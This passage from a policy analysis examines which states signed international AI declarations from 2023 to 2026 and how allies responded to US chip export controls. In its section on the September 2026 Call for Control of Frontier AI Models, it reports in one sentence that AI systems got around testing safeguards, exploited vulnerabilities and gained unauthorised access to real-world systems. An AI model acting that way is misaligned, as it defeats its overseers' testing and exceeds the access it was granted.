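| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | United States | About 31 states in November 2023, over 50 within months | Yes | No |
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | Netherlands, South Korea | Over 50 states | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
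| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | South Korea, United Kingdom | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | South Korea, Netherlands | Over 60 states | Yes | No |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | France, India | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| REAIM Pathways to Action | February 2026 | Spain, as host | 35 states on the day, 40 three weeks later | No | No |
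| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | India | 89 states and two organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Finland, Norway | 20 states and the president of the European Commission | No | No |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | France | 6 states on the first list, 9 on a later one | No | No |

Official lists confirm most of the summit counts. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU for Bletchley. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens by listing the ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative. Only ten countries and the EU signed the summit's separate leaders' declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). For Paris in February 2025, the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists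 58 states and two organisations. An early copy of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* names Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which does not change the total.

The usual figure of 91 endorsers for the New Delhi Declaration includes both countries and organisations. The first 88 were 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Sambad English's *91 countries, global bodies endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, which brings the number of countries to 89.

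Sources disagree about whether China endorsed the first text from REAIM, the summits on military AI, in 2023. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that both China and the United States endorsed it. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a news report in a Pakistani paper, says China endorsed neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 one. RSIS is probably right, because the Dawn report conflates the two texts, calling both a "blueprint for action", which is the title of only the 2024 text.

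### When one of the two powers stayed out

China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul one six months later. The United States signed both, then refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which China signed. All three were general summit statements with no legal force, so comparing their signatories gives a fair idea of how many governments were following either power.

Few states seem to have followed the United States or China in deciding whether to sign. Besides those two, 26 states signed at Bletchley. All but Brazil and Ireland signed again at Seoul, where China did not sign, and 21 of the 26 signed at Paris, where the United States did not. Nineteen signed all three texts.

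The five that joined the United States in not signing at Paris were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. All five have close military ties with Washington, as we would expect if states follow a leader. But so do Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which signed. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a commentary from a Swiss foundation, notes that Egypt, Iran, Jordan and Pakistan did not sign either, and Iran is unlikely to have been following Washington.

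Britain's refusal looks most like a case of following the United States. A British spokesman said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. ICT4Peace wondered whether Britain's wish to protect the "special relationship" with the United States mattered more. Both explanations could be true, and a government that wanted to stay close to Washington would still look for a reason of its own to give in public.

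Canada and Japan backed the Paris summit's statement even though the United States refused to, the opposite of what dependence on Washington would suggest. On 11 February 2025, on the margins of the summit, both also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The United States had signed that convention five months earlier.

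The host country seems to have mattered more than either power. All 27 EU members signed in Paris, and they made up 21 of the 36 signatories that had not signed at Bletchley. Of the other 15, Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal are former French colonies or protectorates. This resembles Henke's finding that states with many ties to the United States were more likely to join its military coalitions. However, France also chose whom to invite, which may explain some of the pattern.

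### Military AI

The United States has led more successfully on military AI. It launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. Endorsing states accept, without legal obligation, that military AI should comply with international law, that senior officials should oversee its most consequential uses, and that forces should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. About 31 states had endorsed it when the Biden administration announced the first endorsements in November 2023, and over 50 had within months. Most of the early endorsers were NATO members or other American allies.

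No other text in the table is known to have gained as many signatories after its launch as the American declaration. The New Delhi Declaration gained three states after the summit, and the 2026 REAIM text gained five. The United States has embassies in most countries and may have added signatories by continuing to ask. Governments may equally have waited to see who else would sign, or needed a few months to get approval from their defence ministries. The order in which states signed would look much the same in all three cases, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

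The REAIM texts are a useful comparison because they cover the same subject and middle powers started the series. Over 50 states endorsed the 2023 text, including the United States and China. Over 60 endorsed the 2024 text, but China did not. In February 2026, 85 states attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain. Of these, 35 signed that year's text on the day, and the number of signatories had reached 40 by 26 February, without the United States or China.

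China's absence in 2024 therefore did not reduce the number of signatories, while the American absence in 2026 coincided with the loss of at least a third of them. Several delegates at A Coruña told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their relations in the coming years, made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This fits the leader view. RSIS also mentions European concern about a possible American annexation of Greenland. Some European governments apparently became more careful about signing without the United States, rather than more willing, which makes sense if they were unsure of American protection and did not want to give offence.

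The text had also changed. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. Under this cost-benefit explanation, signatures would have fallen whatever Washington did.

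It is unclear how much more the 2026 text required. It included two of an expert commission's five core recommendations, on grounding military AI in international law and on national policies that keep humans responsible. It left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS found the nuclear omission unsurprising. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. Governments' interests predict their behaviour very well on this issue because everyone knows which states the rule would bind.

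The summit also took place months late, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum. RSIS rejects some observers' view that a rival UN process was to blame, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The American refusal probably caused a substantial part of the drop, given what the delegates said, but nobody can say how much, because this one drop had four possible causes.

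### The New Delhi declaration

The American government signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact about two weeks after declining to sign at A Coruña. China also signed, and the declaration has more signatories than any other text in the table.

The declaration is also among the mildest, and it imposes no binding duties. The Indian government described it as a shared vision of "collaborative, trusted, resilient and efficient" AI, and an article in its magazine New India Samachar (2026) stresses equity, access and global cooperation. The text's focus on access offered something to governments without AI companies and posed no threat to those with them.

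Barrett's models imply that a treaty can keep many members if it requires little of them, and the New Delhi declaration fits that well. It also fits the view that states follow a leader, since the United States, China and many other states signed. But in February 2026 the same American administration refused one text and accepted another, so its decision must have depended on the subject, the wording or the host, and other governments were considering the same things. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a text mild enough for both the United States and China is likely to suit nearly every state, whether or not any of them is following either power.

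The count is also weak evidence against a norm cascade. Eighty-nine states is well over the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as the tipping point, but after the first three latecomers joined, the total was still 91 in New India Samachar's issue for the second half of March.

### The September call and the United Nations

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call in response to the year's warnings. Its signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region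 access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Two of the names are Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen is listed for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because of the second Finnish name.

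The 20 signatories are a varied group, including Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States did not sign, so Australia, Canada, Denmark and Germany were not following its lead. China did not sign either. Some signatories were probably responding to the danger, but there were far fewer of them than the 89 states that had signed in New Delhi before the year's worst news.

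The absences suggest that some states stayed out because of the burden of strict rules. Besides the two powers, Stanciuc lists Britain, France, India and Japan as missing, and all have AI companies that mandatory testing could burden. Most signatories have no frontier developer, so they could ask for strict rules with almost no burden on themselves. Those outside Europe could also hope for the promised access to expertise. Canada, Germany and the UAE are partial exceptions, since each has AI developers of some size.

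Leaving out the two powers again, the other 26 Bletchley signatories can be followed through to the end of 2026:

| Text | US | China | Signed by how many of the 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | 24 |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | 21 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | 10 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | 3 on the first list, 5 on the later one |

Most of the states that kept signing when one power was missing stopped when both were. Perhaps governments want at least one of the two to take part, since an agreement on frontier AI without either would bind hardly anyone who matters. But the two texts of autumn 2026 were also more demanding, and neither came out of a large summit where states were expected to sign.

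The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the September call on the day of its launch and backed its proposal for an institution. Five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief that same day. The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September.

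A UN mandate greatly raised the odds that a state would join a military coalition, so UN approval could matter a good deal. But a welcome from the secretary-general is much weaker than a mandate. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

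### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, and many participants joined by video. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed.

The signatories made three main promises. First, policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of human control and misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository. Second, everyone involved will take responsibility according to their role. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut them down, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need for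 clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage. Third, signatories will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

These promises are softer than the September demands. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", whereas the September signatories wanted testing to be mandatory. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA considers the text too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody yet knows how signatories will enforce it. France, which had not signed the September call, sponsored this milder one, possibly because it has a frontier developer, Mistral, to protect, or because it prefers to lead.

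It is difficult to establish who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. It says that the text is open to new endorsements and "is being updated". Press reports the next day listed the same six states and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part.

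The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on the morning of 10 November, lists nine states. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and drops one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The nine states are exactly France and the eight governments whose leaders attended the meeting, as reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The three added states may have signed within hours of the meeting, or a Dutch official may have copied the guest list.

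The wording slightly favours the first possibility. The Dutch version includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian version does not, so the Dutch ministry was working from the sponsor's text, not an old draft. Japan and Britain probably did sign, but only the six original names appear on both lists.

All five guests on the first list had signed the September call, and the three not on the list (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) had not. Prior commitment therefore predicts immediate signing better than closeness to France or the United States does. Von Stein found the same pattern in the IMF's treaty, where the governments that signed had mostly made up their minds beforehand.

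If the later list is right, Britain's signature also helps explain why it refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. Britain said then that the statement was too vague about governance and security. Twenty-one months later it signed a more specific text, even though the United States again had not, and this supports its stated reason. But Britain had a different prime minister by then. Andy Burnham planned to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and staying out would have been awkward.

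After the meeting, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, reportedly defended closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), a Lebanese site's summary of the official statements). Her government seems willing to cooperate on testing but wary of common rules.

Few of the signatory states gave anything up. Most of the concrete duties fall on companies, and of the first six states only France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, have a company that signed. The largest developers that signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are American, but the US government did not sign. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that six days later members of the US-led Pax Silica group signed a declaration in San Francisco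 on protecting AI supply chains. Japan and Britain attended that ceremony, but none of the first six states did.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only text discussed here that can become legally binding. It gained 13 signatories (12 states and the EU) in its first five months, up to February 2025, when Canada and Japan signed. It gained eight more in the next twenty months, reaching 21 by late October 2026. A cascade would be expected to speed up, although 12 states may be too few to start one.

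Early signatories were mostly European and mostly small. They were Andorra, Canada, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only Canada, Japan and Norway also signed the Paris statement that month. The two lists overlap so little that governments that sign AI texts hardly form a single group. Some, such as Canada's, sign nearly everything, while others sign what their own regional organisation sponsors.

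The United States, the leading AI power, signed the convention on the first day, but this does not seem to have led many others to sign. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so it was still not in force.

Even in force, the treaty would do little about frontier AI. Its duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI generally, and none specifically targets the general-purpose models that worried the Bletchley signatories. The middle powers' signatures are evidence that they will accept a binding text on AI in principle, but not that they would accept one on frontier training.

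### China as a rival leader

China has also asked other states to follow it. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, a position plainly aimed at American export controls. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN to cooperate on building AI capacity. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

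Through these bodies, China promises developing countries training, technology and a say in the rules, and does not ask them to accept any restraints. That is a good offer for a government whose main worry is being left behind.

Governments can follow both the United States and China on AI as long as neither asks for exclusive commitments. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, and in July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building with more than 140. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 67 must have co-sponsored both.

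The summit record shows little sign that other states followed China when it declined to sign. Of the Bletchley signatories, only Brazil and Ireland joined China in not signing at Seoul in 2024, and the EU, of which Ireland is a member, did sign. The number of REAIM signatories grew in the year China left. ICT4Peace read China's signature at Paris as an attempt to take the lead in AI governance while the United States was absent. If so, it brought France few additional signatories. Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Serbia, which all have close relations with Beijing, were among the new signatories, but most of the others were EU members.

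Like the United States, China appears to have signed selectively. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, all civilian AI summits hosted by third countries. It has not endorsed the American declaration on military AI or, since 2023, any REAIM text. It signed neither of the autumn 2026 calls.

### What signatures cannot show about cause

All the comparisons above are weakened by the sponsors' control over both the guest list and the wording. Every state at Bletchley signed, so the list of signatories reflects whom Britain invited and who came. Only eight foreign governments sent their leaders to the Paris meeting of November 2026, and we can't infer anything about Brazil or Kenya from the fact that they did not sign that day.

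Governments negotiate the wording of a declaration before anyone signs, mostly in private. A sponsor that wants a particular government on the list can weaken the text until that government agrees. The final document then looks as though the government accepted the sponsor's terms, though the sponsor may have made the concessions. One rare visible trace of late changes is the word "verification", which appears in one official version of the Paris Call but not in another. A researcher would need the drafts to find out whether Washington led states to sign the Bletchley Declaration.

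Refusals are also hard to interpret, because the record shows only a missing name. Britain said it stayed out of the Paris statement because the text did too little, while some states stayed out of the 2026 REAIM text because it was too concrete. Other absences are probably not deliberate, because a small foreign ministry may not have anyone assigned to read the draft.

A change of government can also reverse a state's position. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused at Paris three weeks after President Trump took office. The danger and American interests had not changed that much in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. The election explains the reversal better than a model that treats the United States as one actor with stable payoffs.

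Signatures added after the launch are more informative, but there are few of them: about 20 for the American military declaration, five for REAIM in 2026, three for New Delhi and possibly three for the Paris Call. A researcher could ask what each of these governments had received from the sponsor in the weeks before it signed. Even then, the answer might not generalise. A non-binding text commits a government to so little that it may sign out of a mild wish to please the host, and the signature doesn't show whether it had a much stronger reason.

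## Whether states still follow when a joint measure costs them

Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China have cost allied companies sales, so they show better than declarations do how far states will follow a leader. The United States introduced its controls in October 2022 and then pressed its allies to adopt similar rules.

The controls were meant to serve national security and gain an advantage over China, not to protect against AI. They are good evidence of what allies will give up to help Washington against a rival state, but weaker evidence of what allies would give up to make AI safer.

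### The American rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains its export controls on advanced chips in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). On 7 October 2022 the bureau began requiring licences to send China high-performance chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. It also restricted the help that "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) could give to advanced chip production there. The bureau argued that China could use such chips to design weapons, modernise its armed forces and keep its population under surveillance.

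The bureau treated AI mainly as something that would make China stronger. In its 2024 rule, it did warn that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, a standard worry in AI safety. But it gave this as a reason to keep memory chips out of China, and did not ask anyone to train AI more carefully.

American law can also cover goods that companies make abroad. Under the bureau's foreign direct product rules, a foreign company may need an American licence to send certain countries or buyers goods made with American technology, software or tools. For example, if a Chinese company orders AI chips from a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines, the factory needs American permission even though the chips never enter the United States. The October 2022 rules applied this to advanced chips. Since nearly every leading factory depends on American equipment,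 Washington could control trade in them without asking any other government.

Chipmaking machines were harder to control. American equipment makers lost Chinese customers at once, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could mostly go on selling. If those competitors had replaced the lost American sales, the United States would have hurt its own firms and China would have had its factories anyway. This is the free-riding problem from Barrett's models, and the Dutch and Japanese governments were both in a position to undermine the controls.

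### Japan and the Netherlands

Officials from the three countries reached an unpublished understanding in Washington in January 2023. In March the Dutch government told its parliament that it would restrict exports of more machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands had never let ASML sell China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. From 1 September 2023 ASML also needed licences to export its more advanced immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from 23 July. Neither government named China as the target.

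The Netherlands and Japan appeared to risk a lot, but their companies lost little at first. China accounted for 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022, and ASML told investors in March 2023 that it expected the export controls to have no material effect on its forecasts. China's share rose to 29% in 2023 as ASML worked through a backlog of orders for machines it could still sell. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, was getting over 40% of its revenue from China by early 2024. A government deciding in 2023 could reasonably have expected its companies to lose some future sales of the newest machines and keep the rest.

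The cost has since become more visible. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Chinese factories could not have kept stocking up at the 2023 rate forever, so the controls probably explain only part of the fall.

Nobody has reported a cash payment to either country of the kind that Henke found in military coalitions. Washington could instead persuade them by regulating the machines itself. In October 2023 the bureau claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government put the same machines under its own licensing, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for permission. Three months later the bureau extended its foreign direct product rules to chipmaking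 equipment, including machines that contain chips no one could have made without American technology. Modern machines contain many chips, so the rules cover a lot of equipment. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel or Malaysia.

A threat like this can make matching the leader's policy the better choice, even for a country that thinks the policy is mistaken. If the leader can block a company's sales whatever that company's government decides, refusing doesn't protect those sales, and a government that refuses also loses its say over which licences to grant.

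We can only guess how much this mattered in 2023, because the strongest American rules came later and the January talks were private. Japan also has its own reasons to fear a stronger Chinese military. But the Dutch decision of 2024 is hard to explain in any other way, since ASML already needed a licence for those machines, and the decision changed only which office issued it.

### South Korea and Taiwan

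South Korea did not join Japan and the Netherlands in 2023. Its two big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have large factories in China that need a steady supply of American equipment. In October 2022 the United States gave both companies a one-year exemption, and a year later it made the exemption indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the exemption at the end of the year, and it then moved to annual approvals. These give it much more leverage than an indefinite exemption, because it can refuse permission each year.

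South Korean companies also dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The bureau restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024 under American law, without needing a Korean rule.

Taiwan mostly complied through its companies. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, in 2020 after an earlier American rule. Taiwan's government did not require licences for exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, until June 2025. Taiwan has the most obvious security motive of the four, since China claims the island as its territory, but its government formally acted about two years after the Dutch.

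The most likely reason for the difference is that Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments more. American law already covered the most advanced chips made in Korean and Taiwanese factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also acted directly against companies in partner countries. In December 2024 it added 140 names to the Entity List, its register of parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. The bureau's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) places some of them in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

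### Resistance to a second round

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to get allies to go further. As Zhang describes the bill, the administration would first negotiate with allies for comparable restrictions. It would have 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, to decide whether the talks had succeeded. If they had failed and delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself.

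The restrictions would cover immersion machines, as well as repairs, software updates and technical support for machines already installed at designated Chinese factories. The department would normally refuse licences for these. Chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to keep production going, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that China bought legally years ago.

The Dutch government formally rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill from passing. France opposes it too. Congress was nonetheless adding it to the annual defence bill in early December, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

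The Netherlands accepted the 2023 controls, which left the Chinese business of its main company, ASML, largely intact, and has not repealed them. It is now fighting a measure that would greatly reduce that business, which largely fits the cost-benefit view. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter rules would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the American bureau itself wrote in 2024 that China was responding to the restrictions by funding its own equipment makers.

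The United States has also made its request harder to defend by relaxing some of its own controls. Martin's study of sanctions found that other states cooperated more when the state leading the sanctions visibly bore costs. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licences to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. The bureau had also suspended, for a year from November 2025, a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

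American officials could answer that a country that buys chips stays dependent on the seller, whereas one that buys chipmaking machines can learn to do without the seller. They could also note that the MATCH Act's sponsors are in Congress, while the administration eased the chip rules. These points may do little to reassure a Dutch minister who has to explain the lost sales at home.

### Who joined Pax Silica

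The State Department has tried a gentler approach with Pax Silica, an American-led group it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It too is about rivalry. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States would win the AI race and had to make American-led systems "the global default".

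Seven states signed Pax Silica's founding declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology policy institute. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the founding summit but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, a report from South Korea's public broadcaster.

| Date | Who joined | Benefits reported for joiners |
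|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | A joint response to dumping and overproduction, and a place in an American-led supply chain |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Closer technology ties with Washington, including an AI partnership for the UAE |
| February 2026 | India | Better relations with Washington during trade talks |
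| By May 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | For Norway, a leading role in mineral supply and a promise to expand market access |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | Faster shipping through Panama, a joint economic zone in Kazakhstan, and training |

Totals for the summer and autumn range from 22 to 26. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives Helberg's figure of 22 in late June, and ITIF counted 25 by August. The totals differ partly because of whether they include Taiwan, which Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists alongside 24 countries and the EU.

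All of them signed the same declaration. According to KBS World, they agreed to keep supplies for the AI industry stable, reduce dependence that others could exploit, and cooperate more closely against unfair competition. The declaration is not binding and includes no promise to adopt any particular export control. Bean notes criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States, and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

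The timing of some signatures suggests that governments wanted something from Washington other than secure supply chains. India, which was not in the founding group, signed in February during the AI summit in New Delhi, while the two governments were trying to finish a trade deal after what The Siasat Daily (2026), an Indian newspaper, calls severe strain in relations. India's signature looks like bandwagoning for profit. Norway had something to sell, and RTTNews (2026) reports that the State Department wanted it to lead on minerals. The Gulf states had needed American licences for advanced chips since October 2023, which gave them a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

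The June joiners received the most specific offers. Helberg announced $50 million for Pax Pass, a system that gives members pre-approved, faster processing when they ship AI-related goods through Panama. He also announced plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and a training programme with Stanford University. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the EU joined the same week, after France initially opposed it.

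Pax Silica is sometimes called a club whose members could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, a description the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports but does not adopt. Economists use "club" for a group that can withhold benefits from outsiders, and in that sense Pax Silica is barely a club so far. Pax Pass is such a benefit, but a minor one, and joining does not guarantee access to advanced chips, which is what most governments want.

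In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity in June. According to Brookings, the letter tells them they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July and which Kazakhstan had also joined. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with no connection to Beijing.

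The statement those 35 countries signed commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That commitment is in tension with most AI safety proposals. Three months later Finland and Norway, both members of Pax Silica, launched the call for mandatory testing of frontier models, so membership evidently did not stop them from taking a different position on safety.

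### San Francisco and Paris

On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris Call, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories agreed on definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, affirmed that protecting them is "a shared endeavor", and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including ones on supply chains and AI security. The declaration refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules.

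| Text signed in November 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Paris Call only | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway; also Sierra Leone on the later list |
| San Francisco Declaration only | Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United States |
| Both, if the later Paris list is right | Japan, United Kingdom |

No state on the first Paris list signed the San Francisco text. At first sight, this supports the view that states follow a leader, with one group following Washington and another following Paris. The San Francisco signatories include several states that rely heavily on American protection, such as Japan, South Korea and Qatar.

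But dependence does not separate the two groups well. Bahrain signed in Paris even though it hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Canada, the Netherlands and Norway are NATO allies. On the other side, India has no alliance with the United States.

A simpler explanation is that the San Francisco signatories were the first ten members of Pax Silica and signed at an event called the Founders Retreat. The two groups match exactly unless Greece joined before June, as The Siasat Daily's February list of members implies. Canada and France were not members in their own right, and Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had joined after the first ten.

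The Paris list also depended on invitations. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the meeting continued contacts that leaders and AI companies made at the G7 summit in Évian in June. That may be why Canada, Japan and Britain took part. The leaders of Australia and South Korea did not attend.

The subjects also differ. A state with chip factories, minerals or money to invest has reasons to join an agreement on supply chains whatever it thinks about testing frontier models. Australia, Singapore and the UAE had all signed the September call for mandatory testing, but the United States had not. The two November lists therefore seem to reflect different hosts and agendas more than rival camps.

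More signatures could have made this clearer. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco text the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but by early December there was no news that they had. If the Netherlands had signed, it would have been on both lists.

China objected to the declaration. VOA (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration was mild enough to let signatories work with China, and some were careful not to choose sides. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that within days Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of cooperating with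 China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

### When the leader's controls reach its partners

The American chip rule of 16 November applied to some of the states that had signed in San Francisco the day before. The bureau restricted data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there might pass them on to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes an exemption for users with American headquarters. An American company can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Singapore without a licence if the supplier reports the sale, while a Singaporean company normally needs one.

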